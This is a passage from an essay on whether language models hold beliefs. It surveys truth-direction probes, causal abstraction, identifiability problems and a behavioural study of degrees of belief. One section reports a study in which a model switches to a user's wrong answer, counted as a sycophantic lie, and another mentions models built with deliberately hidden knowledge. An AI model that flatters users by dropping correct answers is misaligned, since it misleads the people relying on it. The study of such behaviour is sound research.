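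When the prompt began "Is the following correct?", the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those for the same statements alone. Different wordings of the question led to similar directions. Instructions also helped probes trained on sums with two operations generalise to simple facts. These probes transferred weakly without an instruction, but with one their average AUROC on simple facts was 0.96. Perhaps the model doesn't fully assess a statement until asked to, just as people can read a sentence without considering whether it is true. In that case, probing unprompted statements would miss some of what the model would believe if asked.

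More capable models seem to have more consistent truth directions. In Marks and Tegmark's study, the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the largest one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also reports preliminary evidence that consistent directions appear only in capable models, though it did not test whether the models use them.

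### General and specific truth directions

The studies so far mostly vary the form of a statement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) also varies the kind of truth. The researchers collected statements that were true by definition, by logic, empirically, ethically or in fiction, along with several kinds of lie. For one set, they asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science questions, then asked again after a user with, for example, a doctorate in mathematics had given a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that as a sycophantic lie.

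Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that the earlier failures don't rule out a general direction, since a probe trained on too few kinds of statement may fail to find it.

However, a model that switches to an expert's answer may have changed its mind rather than lied. If so, a probe for its beliefs should not mark the new answer as false. Such cases may explain some of the poor results on sycophancy.

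Next they looked for more specific directions. They trained a probe on all the data, removed the direction it found from the activations, and repeated this several times. They also removed directions that only some kinds of statement shared, then trained new probes on one kind at a time. These still did well on their own kind, but were close to chance on the others. So the model has directions that carry information about many kinds of truth, directions shared by a few kinds, and directions specific to one.

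To see which of these the model uses, Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller model's activations along general and specific directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Shifting along specific directions increased this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while shifting along the general direction reduced it by about 7 per cent. These effects were small and rarely changed which answer the model preferred. The test was also biased towards the specific directions, because the questions were all factual and the general direction partly reflected sycophancy. Marks and Tegmark found a far larger effect when they used a direction found from statements about cities to shift a model's judgements about Spanish words, although they measured only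 whether the model labelled a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE".

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones. Suppose that statements about cities have activations $(T, 0)$ and statements about animals have $(0, T)$, where $T$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The model then has two separate codes for truth, yet the single probe (1, 1) scores $T$ on both subjects. So a probe that works on every subject does not show that the model has a single code for truth. The direction (1, 1) is also less suitable for steering. Turning a false statement about cities, (−1, 0), into a true one requires adding (2, 0). A shift of the same length along (1, 1) produces roughly (0.4, 1.4), which only partly corrects the first coordinate and makes the second large when it is normally zero.

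### Testing attention heads

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They trained linear probes on the vectors that pass from layer to layer and on the outputs of individual attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as evidence of uniformity. They found the results for individual heads especially encouraging, and concluded that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism.

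This is more direct evidence than a high accuracy score, because it also covers use. But a probe trained on varied data can pass the test for uniformity by combining several codes, as (1, 1) does in the example with cities and animals. The results for heads also raise the possibility that a single model has more than one realiser. If two heads each carry a tag for "Canberra is the capital of Australia", they might be parts of one mechanism, or either might be enough alone. To find out, a researcher would have to change the tags separately and then together, as with the two pathways that each supplied "Canberra".

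### Whether uniformity is too strong a condition

If belief is multiply realisable, there seems to be no reason why a model should represent truth in the same way for every subject. An argument for dropping uniformity goes like this:

1. What makes a state a belief is its functional role.
2. Different codes could fill that role for different subjects in the same model.
3. So a model could have beliefs without a uniform representation of truth.

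Herrmann and Levinstein could accept all of this. They say that a model with a "piecemeal" way of tracking truth would have beliefs in some sense, but would lack a single belief-like representation. They call uniformity a pragmatic condition because it is meant to make a representation useful to researchers, who need to read the model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. They also expect the standard for uniformity to change as methods improve. If a theory implied that the truth of simple statements should be read from one layer and the truth of complicated statements from a later one, reading both layers could count as a single decoding method.

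Those are good reasons to want a uniform probe, but they don't justify denying that a model has beliefs when no such probe works. Whether a model believes something shouldn't depend on how easy its beliefs are to measure.

The case for keeping uniformity is that, without it, almost any collection of correlates could pass as belief. In the two-dimensional example, the second activation is $2TP$. It is positive for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and negative for both sentences about Japan, so it may measure only whether the two names go together. Suppose a researcher may use one probe for affirmative statements and another, with the sign reversed, for negated ones. The readings from this activation are then always right, and they are coherent, since a sentence and its negation always get opposite readings. But the network has only represented that Paris goes with France,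 and the researcher has handled the negation by choosing the probe. Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly rule this out by counting a direction that flips with the subject as a different way of decoding.

A linear probe reading 4,096 activations can fit any labelling of 4,096 statements, even a random one, provided that no statement's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Testing the probe on new statements guards against a coincidental fit, but the probe may still be detecting a property that correlates with truth only in one narrow subject.

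A compromise is to allow different codes for truth if the network later uses them in the same ways. Suppose a model has one code for the truth of statements about capitals and another for sums. If we switch "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from true to false in the first code, the model should deny the sentence and stop addressing letters for the Australian government to Canberra. If we do the same to "37 + 15 = 52" in the second, it should deny the sum and stop ordering 52 chairs for groups of 37 and 15. If it has to judge whether both statements are true, either change should alter its answer. A mere association between names would not have all these effects. But if a later part of the network combined the association with the word "not" and used the result in these ways, the two together could realise a belief, because the network would then do what the researcher's choice of probe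 did before.

Davies required all of a system's answers of one type to have a common cause. The compromise requires common effects instead. This suits belief better, because beliefs about different subjects have different causes but can all contribute to the same decision.

The two codes will sometimes lead to a shared state later in the network, and one might argue that this state is the real belief. In that case the researcher looked for uniformity too early in the network, and probing later layers should reveal it. But each code could also connect separately to answering, reasoning and acting, with no shared state in between. The model would still do all three in the same way on both subjects, so a functionalist would have no reason to say that it has beliefs about only one of them.

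The variety of uses matters because steering a single kind of answer is weak evidence of belief. Marks and Tegmark found that in the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction trained only to separate likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 for turning "FALSE" labels into "TRUE" and 0.54 for the reverse. The same direction was unreliable as a classifier of true and false statements. The steering probably worked because truth and likelihood almost always coincided in the Spanish statements they used. There is no exact number of uses that two codes must share, and people's beliefs don't guide everything they do either, but a test that includes advice, inference and combined judgements would be much harder to pass by accident.

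### A model's belief and a character's belief

A model that reads "Anna believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney" has to represent what Anna believes without believing it. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct could identify both what a story's main character believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe. More heads carried information about the observer's beliefs than about the character's. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto et al., 2024) examined twelve models and found that such representations have a clear structure but depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

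Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other knowing. They found that the model uses a mechanism called a lookback. While processing the story, the model stores information at one token along with an address, and later places a copy of the address, called the pointer, at another token. When the information is needed, an attention head matches the pointer with the address and brings the information forward.

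Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep a character's belief separate from the facts of the story. They gave models texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They then searched for a small part of the activations that controlled the answer, so that copying it from a run with another colour would make the model give that colour instead.

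The part that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95 per cent of its usual effect. Steele and colleagues call it a value slot, since it holds a colour but doesn't determine whose view the colour belongs to. A different part of the activations, which they call a router, determines that at the end of the question. When they copied the router from a run about Anna's belief about another object of a different colour, the model switched from giving the cup's real colour to giving the colour Anna believed it was, and never gave the other object's colour. Removing the router for belief from one model reduced correct answers about belief from 96 per cent to zero.

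A probe at the colour word could identify perfectly whether the colour was in the clause about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But changing the value slot at that word did not switch the answer between Anna's belief and reality. A researcher who relied on the probe would have looked for the difference between belief and reality in the wrong place.

In a small example from the same work, a text either states Anna's belief directly or leaves the model to infer it from what she saw. Changing which character's painting she saw changed the inferred belief in 99 per cent of cases, but hardly ever affected a stated belief. The two kinds of belief therefore depend on the text in different ways, yet a part of the activations that controlled one kind also controlled the other, with 74 to 97 per cent of its usual effect in models without instruction training. By the standard of common effects,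 these are two mechanisms for arriving at one representation of Anna's belief.

None of this shows that the *model* believes the cup is red, because there is no cup and "in reality" refers only to the facts of the story. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether what they found meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. A model can represent at least three things about a subject: what a character believes, what is true in the story, and what is true in the world. Most tests of truth directions cannot distinguish these because they use plain factual statements, where the last two are the same and no character disagrees. Ying and colleagues found that their probes for empirical truth also worked on fictional statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", so at least some truth directions seem to mark what is true in whatever setting a sentence belongs to.

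A researcher could separate a model's own beliefs from its representations of a story and of a character's beliefs by using a novel in which the capital of Australia is Melbourne and Anna thinks it is Sydney. The model should answer "Sydney" when asked what Anna thinks, "Melbourne" when asked about the novel, and "Canberra" when asked where to write to the real Australian government. If a probe marks "The capital of Australia is Melbourne" as true throughout the novel, it is tracking the story. A representation of the model's own belief should still have Canberra as the capital, and changing it should change where the model says to write, but not its answers about Anna or the novel.

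## Checking whether the data fit more than one explanation

A researcher might describe some activations as a truth tag for "Canberra is the capital of Australia", while someone else describes them differently and predicts the result of every experiment just as well. Statisticians call a model identifiable when only one setting of its parameters fits the data. In a similar sense, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no rival fits the evidence.

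A failure of identifiability is easy to confuse with multiple realisation. In multiple realisation there are two mechanisms. The storing system and the inferring system may both believe that Canberra is the capital, and finding out how one of them does it doesn't weaken the case for the other. When an explanation isn't identifiable, there may be only one mechanism, which the researcher can describe in two ways that both fit the data. Suppose a neuron can be described as encoding either the proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia or only the fact that the names "Canberra" and "Australia" often occur together. Evidence about what the neuron does is then not yet evidence for the belief. But if every description that fits the data includes a state with the role of the belief, the researcher can ascribe the belief without choosing between them.

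### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two statements is true. One way to compute it is to check whether at least one statement is true and whether both are, then output true if at least one is but not both. Another is to check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is, then output true in either case. In the table, 1 means true and 0 means false.

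| First statement | Second statement | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The methods give the same output for every input, so we can't tell from its behaviour which one the network uses. But their intermediate steps differ. If the two statements are "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a network using one method represents that at least one statement is true, while a network using the other represents that only the first is true. To list the network's judgements, we would need to know which method it uses.

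### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what implementing a computation means. In the form researchers usually test, it works like this:

1. Write the algorithm down as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones.
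2. Choose a group of neurons for each variable, and a map that gives the variable's value for any activations of those neurons.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the base, but give one variable's neurons the activations they have on the source.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. Run it on the base, but give the variable the value it has on the source.
5. Compare the two answers. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if they agree for every variable, or combination of variables, and every choice of inputs.

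In symbols, the requirement is

$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$.

Here $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, $H$ is the algorithm, $\omega$ translates the intervention into one on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. Step 3 is ordinary patching. The theory adds a prediction about what each patch should do, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. The equation alone does not specify where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, so step 2 assigns each variable its own neurons.

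This is a much stricter test than comparing outputs, but a network can still pass it for both exclusive-or methods. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 or 0 depending on whether each statement is true. The first layer computes

$p = \max(0, a - b)$, $\quad q = \max(0, b - a)$, $\quad r = \max(0, a + b - 1)$,

and the second computes $u = p + q + r$ and $v = r$. The output is $y = u - v$, and the network answers yes if $y$ is above 0.5. In the first layer, $p$ means "only the first" and $q$ means "only the second". In the second layer, $u$ means "at least one" and $v$ means "both".

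Suppose both statements are true in the base, so the normal answer is no, and only the first is true in the source. If we copy $p = 1$ from the source, then $u = 2$, $v = 1$ and $y = 1$, so the answer becomes yes. The "only" method predicts this, because "only the first" is now true. If we instead copy $v = 0$ from the source, then $y = 1 - 0 = 1$ and the answer again becomes yes. The other method predicts this, because at least one statement is true and "both" is now false. The predictions also hold for every other swap, so both methods are causal abstractions of the same network.

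The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different layers, and a full account would include both. But finding either one alone would give a researcher a perfect score and no sign that anything was missing. Ablation gives some reason to prefer the "only" method. If we set $r$ to zero, the network never registers that both statements are true, yet it still answers every question correctly.

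### Counting explanations in small networks

Researchers usually look for one explanation and stop when they find it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively for explanations. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies for explaining how a network computes its answers. One is to find a circuit that gives the right answers without the rest of the network, then work out what its neurons compute. The other is to choose an algorithm, then look for neurons that match its variables under interventions. They found more than one answer at each step of both strategies.

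| Question | Result for the exclusive-or network |
|---|---|
| Which circuit produces the behaviour? | 85 circuits each do so perfectly |
| What does a given circuit compute? | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm does the network carry out? | Both of the algorithms tested fit perfectly |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 perfect mappings for the two algorithms together |

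The 85 circuits have 45,543 interpretations in total. This number is so large partly because an interpretation only has to match the activations on normal runs. Suppose a neuron's activation is $a + b$, so that it is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. The neuron computes "at least one" if we draw the line between "off" and "on" at 0.5, and "both" if we draw it at 1.5. Either line may be acceptable, and these choices multiply across neurons. Some of the 85 circuits may also be a smaller circuit with harmless connections added.

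The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because each passed every intervention. Some may pick out the same variable as the network carries it from one layer to the next, but that wouldn't explain why two different algorithms both fit.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logical tasks and found that larger networks had more explanations. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

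Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. This is mildly encouraging, since a language model has to do many tasks with the same neurons. But nobody can run such a search on a large language model, and Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each change an answer, which suggests that the problem persists.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

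In real networks, individual neurons rarely correspond to an algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and classifies the pairs as alike if both contain matching objects or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. Researchers couldn't match its variables to any groups of neurons until they rotated a layer's activations, after which the match was good. Rotation should be allowed because a rotated network works in the same way as the original. But once we allow the activations to be transformed before the test, we have to decide how much transformation to allow.

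*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few conditions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it if there is no limit on the map between them. We therefore can't allow just any map. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, that some activations in each layer lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

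The proof works because the map can contain the whole algorithm. Each input has its own activations, so the map can list, for each pattern of activations, the values that the algorithm's variables would have on that input. For each combination of values that a swap could produce, it can also list activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The interventions all succeed only because whoever built the map had already worked out what the algorithm would do. The researcher who switches probes for negated sentences makes a similar mistake.

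Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They used texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with something like "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, a small reversible neural network, this algorithm perfectly fitted language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. It also fitted two small trained models that couldn't do the task. A map limited to rotations came close to a perfect fit only after a model had been fully trained.

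Researchers who allow only rotations and similar maps may miss variables that a network encodes in a more complicated way. But if they allow any map, even a perfect fit is no evidence that the network encodes the variables. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map.

### Rocks, walls and automata

In 1988, Putnam made a similar argument about physical objects as part of his case against his earlier theory of mind. He claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would therefore have minds.

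Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains how a rock is supposed to implement an automaton. A rock's exact physical state never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so we can call its states in the seven successive minutes $s_1$ to $s_7$. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. If we define A as "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B as "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

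In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argued that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He thought this should worry supporters of multiple realisability. If a system realises a program whenever we can assign the right symbols to its states, then anything complex enough realises every program.

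Chalmers replied that the rock matches only one run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock would also have had to move from state A to state B if conditions had been slightly different, and Putnam's construction doesn't guarantee that it would.

This reply is not enough by itself, as Chalmers acknowledged. Suppose one machine answers zero to every input and keeps a record of its inputs. Another machine works out whether each input is a prime number, then answers zero anyway. If we add a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it, the simple machine meets the requirement for implementing the complicated one, because every history of inputs leaves it in a different state, and we can match each of these states to whatever state the complicated machine would be in after the same inputs.

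Chalmers therefore proposed using automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules require. Very few systems meet these conditions for a complex automaton.

Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. Tim Maudlin raised a similar doubt about consciousness in 1989, since it is hard to see how disabling a connection that a system isn't using could change what it experiences now. This seems less of a problem for belief, because on most theories, believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia is partly a matter of what one would say or do if the subject came up.

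Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem about flexible maps as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because causal abstraction already requires separate variables and correct responses to interventions. The theorem doesn't apply to rocks, because it covers only networks that solve the task. But if we accept any map, it implies that every such network implements every algorithm for the task.

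Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would exclude these maps, but it would also exclude rotations, and therefore the network that judges pairs of objects. Searle would say that no restriction can help, because an observer always reads the computation into the system. He is partly right, since researchers do choose the map. But their choice doesn't determine whether an intervention has the effect the map predicts, and a map fitted to one set of inputs can be wrong about others.

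### Ways to narrow the choice

#### Limiting the map

The best argument for allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. If a variable is readable only through an elaborate map, the network itself is less likely to use it. However, allowing only linear maps would miss other codes that some networks use. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence stored each symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector instead of its direction.

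A linear map can also fit a variable that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a deliberately absurd algorithm that gives sentences about men a singular verb and sentences about women a plural one. Suppose a network has two activations. The first is −1 for men and 1 for women, and has no effect on the verb. The second makes the verb plural when it is above zero. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" are both singular, so their activations are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5).

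Suppose the map picks out the diagonal direction (1, 1) instead. Replacing the man's value along this diagonal with the woman's adds (1, 1) to his activations, giving (0, 0.5). The second activation is now above zero, so the network continues with "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose it, because the diagonal combines a direction that distinguishes men from women with one that changes the verb.

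They found such a feature in a real model, Pythia-1B. Rotations alone had a modest effect, but adding a linear transformation of just two dimensions controlled the verb reliably.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of map found a more plausible variable, which records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. People carry a one to get 27 + 64 = 91, but not to get 18 + 11 = 29. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues copied the variable's value from the second sum to the first, the model tended to answer 81, as it should if the variable were real. But removing the two dimensions that contained the variable lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model could evidently add without them. This isn't conclusive evidence against the variable, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss.

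Another check is to compare the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two were at right angles in this case and in the example about gender, but they could line up when the variable was one the model does use, whether the subject is singular or plural.

A direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones might play no part in how the model chooses its answers. A map could combine it with another direction that changes "TRUE" to "FALSE", and the result would both classify statements and steer answers. Finding a direction that does both is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it may seem.

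#### Preferring simpler explanations

Researchers could choose the smallest circuit, or the algorithm with the fewest steps. Simple explanations are easier to use, and a network that has learned a general method may well have learned a fairly simple one. But it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks. Simplicity also depends on whether we count the map as well as the algorithm, because a flexible map can make the algorithm very simple by containing all the complexity itself.

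#### Predicting new cases

A better reason to prefer an explanation is that it correctly predicts results on inputs that weren't used to find it. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the child does this by comparing each pair, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. They cite similar evidence from language models. Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) found that locating a variable with a linear map helped them predict how models handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

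Flexible maps do badly on this kind of test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that a map fitted to sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. The map had apparently memorised facts about the names instead of capturing a method that the model applies to any name.

New inputs help only if the rival explanations predict different outputs for them. The two exclusive-or methods always give the same answer, so new questions can't distinguish them. A researcher would need to find an intervention that affects the two methods differently, or see how the network changes with further training. Rival explanations of a belief usually do predict different outputs for some inputs. For example, if one explanation is that the model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia and another is that it only links the two names, they will give different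 predictions about where the model sends a letter to the Australian government.

#### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers sometimes need to know only whether two networks work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for this that doesn't require describing the algorithm. It starts from the idea that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

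For each network, they make variants by changing parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. A network and its variant should have the same interpretation. They then check which is more similar to the original network's representations, its own variant's or the other network's, where similarity means how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should win about half the time. Repeating this $n$ times in both directions gives the score

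$1 - |s/n - 1|$,

where $s$ is the number of times a network's own variant was at least as similar. If the variant always wins, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If it wins half the time, $s = n$ and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs with two different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm scored 0.01. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with two names, which earlier research suggested the two families solve differently. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

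This is impressive, but it doesn't fully avoid the identifiability problem. To make variants of a language model, researchers must already know which parts don't matter, and Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had found. If many circuits fit, the score may depend on which one they start from. The test also doesn't measure what the networks represent. It could show that two models handle a statement about Canberra in the same way without showing that either believes it.

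### When prediction and control are enough

One can also deny that there has to be a single correct explanation. Physicists can describe a falling ball in terms of forces or energy and get the same predictions. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should stop looking for the one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which level is the real one. Similarly, it makes sense to judge a description of a network by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

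This attitude is reasonable for many purposes. If an engineer wants a model to stop giving a certain answer, and changing one direction reliably stops it without causing other problems, it may not matter whether the model normally uses that direction. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements any algorithm that fits under some map, but add that many of these claims will explain very little. We usually want to know what a network will do next, and are rarely interested in its behaviour on a fixed list of inputs.

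Whether prediction and control are enough to ascribe a belief depends on the theory of belief. For interpretationists, if two descriptions of a model's internals predict the same behaviour in every situation, they support the same beliefs, and there may be nothing left to disagree about. For representationalists, though, control is not enough. The parasite feature in Pythia let researchers control the verb, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model takes women to be plural.

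## Combining internal evidence with behaviour

Suppose a researcher searches a model for a particular mechanism that realises the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and doesn't find it. The more often other mechanisms realise this belief, the less the failed search counts against the model having it. Finding the mechanism would be strong evidence that the model has the belief, however common the other mechanisms are.

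### Why a positive result counts for more

The numbers in this example are assumptions. The researcher starts 70 per cent confident that the model has the belief. The detector, perhaps a probe combined with a patching experiment, finds one particular mechanism 90 per cent of the time when a model uses it. In models without the belief, the detector gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time.

Of 1,000 models like this one, 700 would have the belief and 300 would not. If the mechanism is the only realiser, the detector finds it in 630 of the 700 and misses it in 70. Among the other 300, it gives 15 false alarms and 285 correct negatives. So 70 of the 355 negative results come from models with the belief, and a negative result lowers the probability of the belief from 0.7 to 70/355, or about 0.20.

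Now suppose that only half of the 700 models with the belief have it through this mechanism. The detector finds the mechanism in 315 of those 350 models and in none of the other 350.

| | The mechanism is the only realiser | The mechanism accounts for half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the belief, positive result | 630 | 315 |
| Models with the belief, negative result | 70 | 385 |
| Models without the belief, positive result | 15 | 15 |
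| Models without the belief, negative result | 285 | 285 |
| Probability of the belief after a positive result | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the belief after a negative result | 0.20 | 0.57 |

For simplicity, the second column leaves out false alarms in models that use another mechanism. Counting them changes the last two figures only slightly, to 0.96 and 0.56.

More generally, if the mechanism accounts for a share $s$ of cases, a positive result multiplies the odds of the belief by

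$\frac{0.9s}{0.05} = 18s$,

and a negative result multiplies them by

$\frac{1 - 0.9s}{0.95}$.

When $s$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the first factor falls from 18 to 9, which is still large. The second rises from about 0.11 to 0.58, so a negative result becomes much weaker evidence. Positive results also become weaker evidence if the mechanism is rare. With $s = 0.1$, and counting all false alarms, a positive result raises the probability to 0.86 and a negative one lowers it only to 0.68.

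If a second detector found the other half's mechanism equally reliably, and its false alarms were independent of the first detector's, two negative results would lower the probability to about 0.21, almost the same as with a single realiser.

The strength of a positive result as evidence depends much more on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 30 per cent instead of 5, a positive result in the second column would raise the probability only from 0.70 to 0.78. A rate that high is quite possible for a detector that also responds to a mere association between two names, or to what is true in a story.

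### Estimating the numbers

A researcher could estimate the detector's false-alarm rate by running it on statements the model could not have learned, such as facts about a company founded after its training. The sample should also include near misses, such as cases where a model links "Canberra" with "Australia" but can't use the link for anything else.

The hit rate is harder to estimate, because the researcher needs models that definitely have the belief. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, faced a similar problem when they trained a probe to recognise correct answers. They used mostly questions that the model already answered correctly, assuming that it probably knew those answers. This is a sensible start, but it favours mechanisms that make a fact easy to express, and the detector may do worse on other mechanisms. Friedl and colleagues suggest building models with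 deliberately hidden knowledge to test methods of eliciting it. The researcher then knows the right result in advance, though the way of planting the knowledge may also favour one mechanism.

The researcher doesn't need to estimate $s$ separately, because the calculation uses only the overall rate at which the detector finds the belief in models that have it. In the second column, this rate is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, or 45 per cent. The researcher could measure it directly by trying the detector on many models that clearly have the belief. But the measured rate may not hold for a new model, which may use a different mixture of mechanisms.

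All of these estimates rely on behaviour at some point, because researchers usually pick out the clear cases of belief by what models say and do.

### Predicting many decisions from one number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief can predict a model's responses to many different prompts. Their test is close to what an interpretationist would want, and it uses no evidence from inside the model.

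Each case gives a model some evidence about a yes-or-no question. In the medical cases, the model reads a patient's profile, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. Other cases come from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the rest, the model reads about a social science experiment and predicts which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

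They took 500 cases from each domain and asked nine models for 16 outputs per case. Three of the outputs were estimates, such as a probability between 0 and 1. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve put four decisions in three equivalent ways. For example, the model had to decide whether to screen the patient:

- if it should do so whenever the probability of disease is at least 10 per cent;
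- if missing a sick patient costs nine times as much as screening a healthy one.

The third version offered a bet that gains 9 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 otherwise. A model that is 15 per cent confident of disease and maximises its average score should say yes to all three. When the threshold is 20 per cent and the other numbers change to match, it should say no to all three.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has an unobserved degree of belief $z$, and that the probability of a yes in decision $j$ depends on it through

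$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes}) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$, with $\beta_j > 0$,

where $\text{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$. The two constants determine how high $z$ must be before the model tends to say yes, and how sharply it switches. They fitted the constants on one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others.

The formula is deliberately simple, and it requires that a higher $z$ always make a yes more likely. Without a limit on how outputs depend on $z$, one number could encode any behaviour, much as an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to a network. More flexible formulas, and a version with two hidden numbers instead of one, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

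The results depended strongly on capability. In the table, concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, so chance is 0.5.

| Test | Most capable models | Less capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Predict decisions from estimates, or estimates from decisions | Concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, with 60 to 90 per cent of the variation explained | Much lower on both measures |
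| Predict decisions in a framing or domain not used for fitting | Roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation explained | Much less accurate |
| Use only the model's stated probability to infer $z$ | Over 90 per cent of the predictive performance remains in the best models | Considerably more is lost |
| Compare equivalent framings | Little difference | Many models need a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the same choice in other words |

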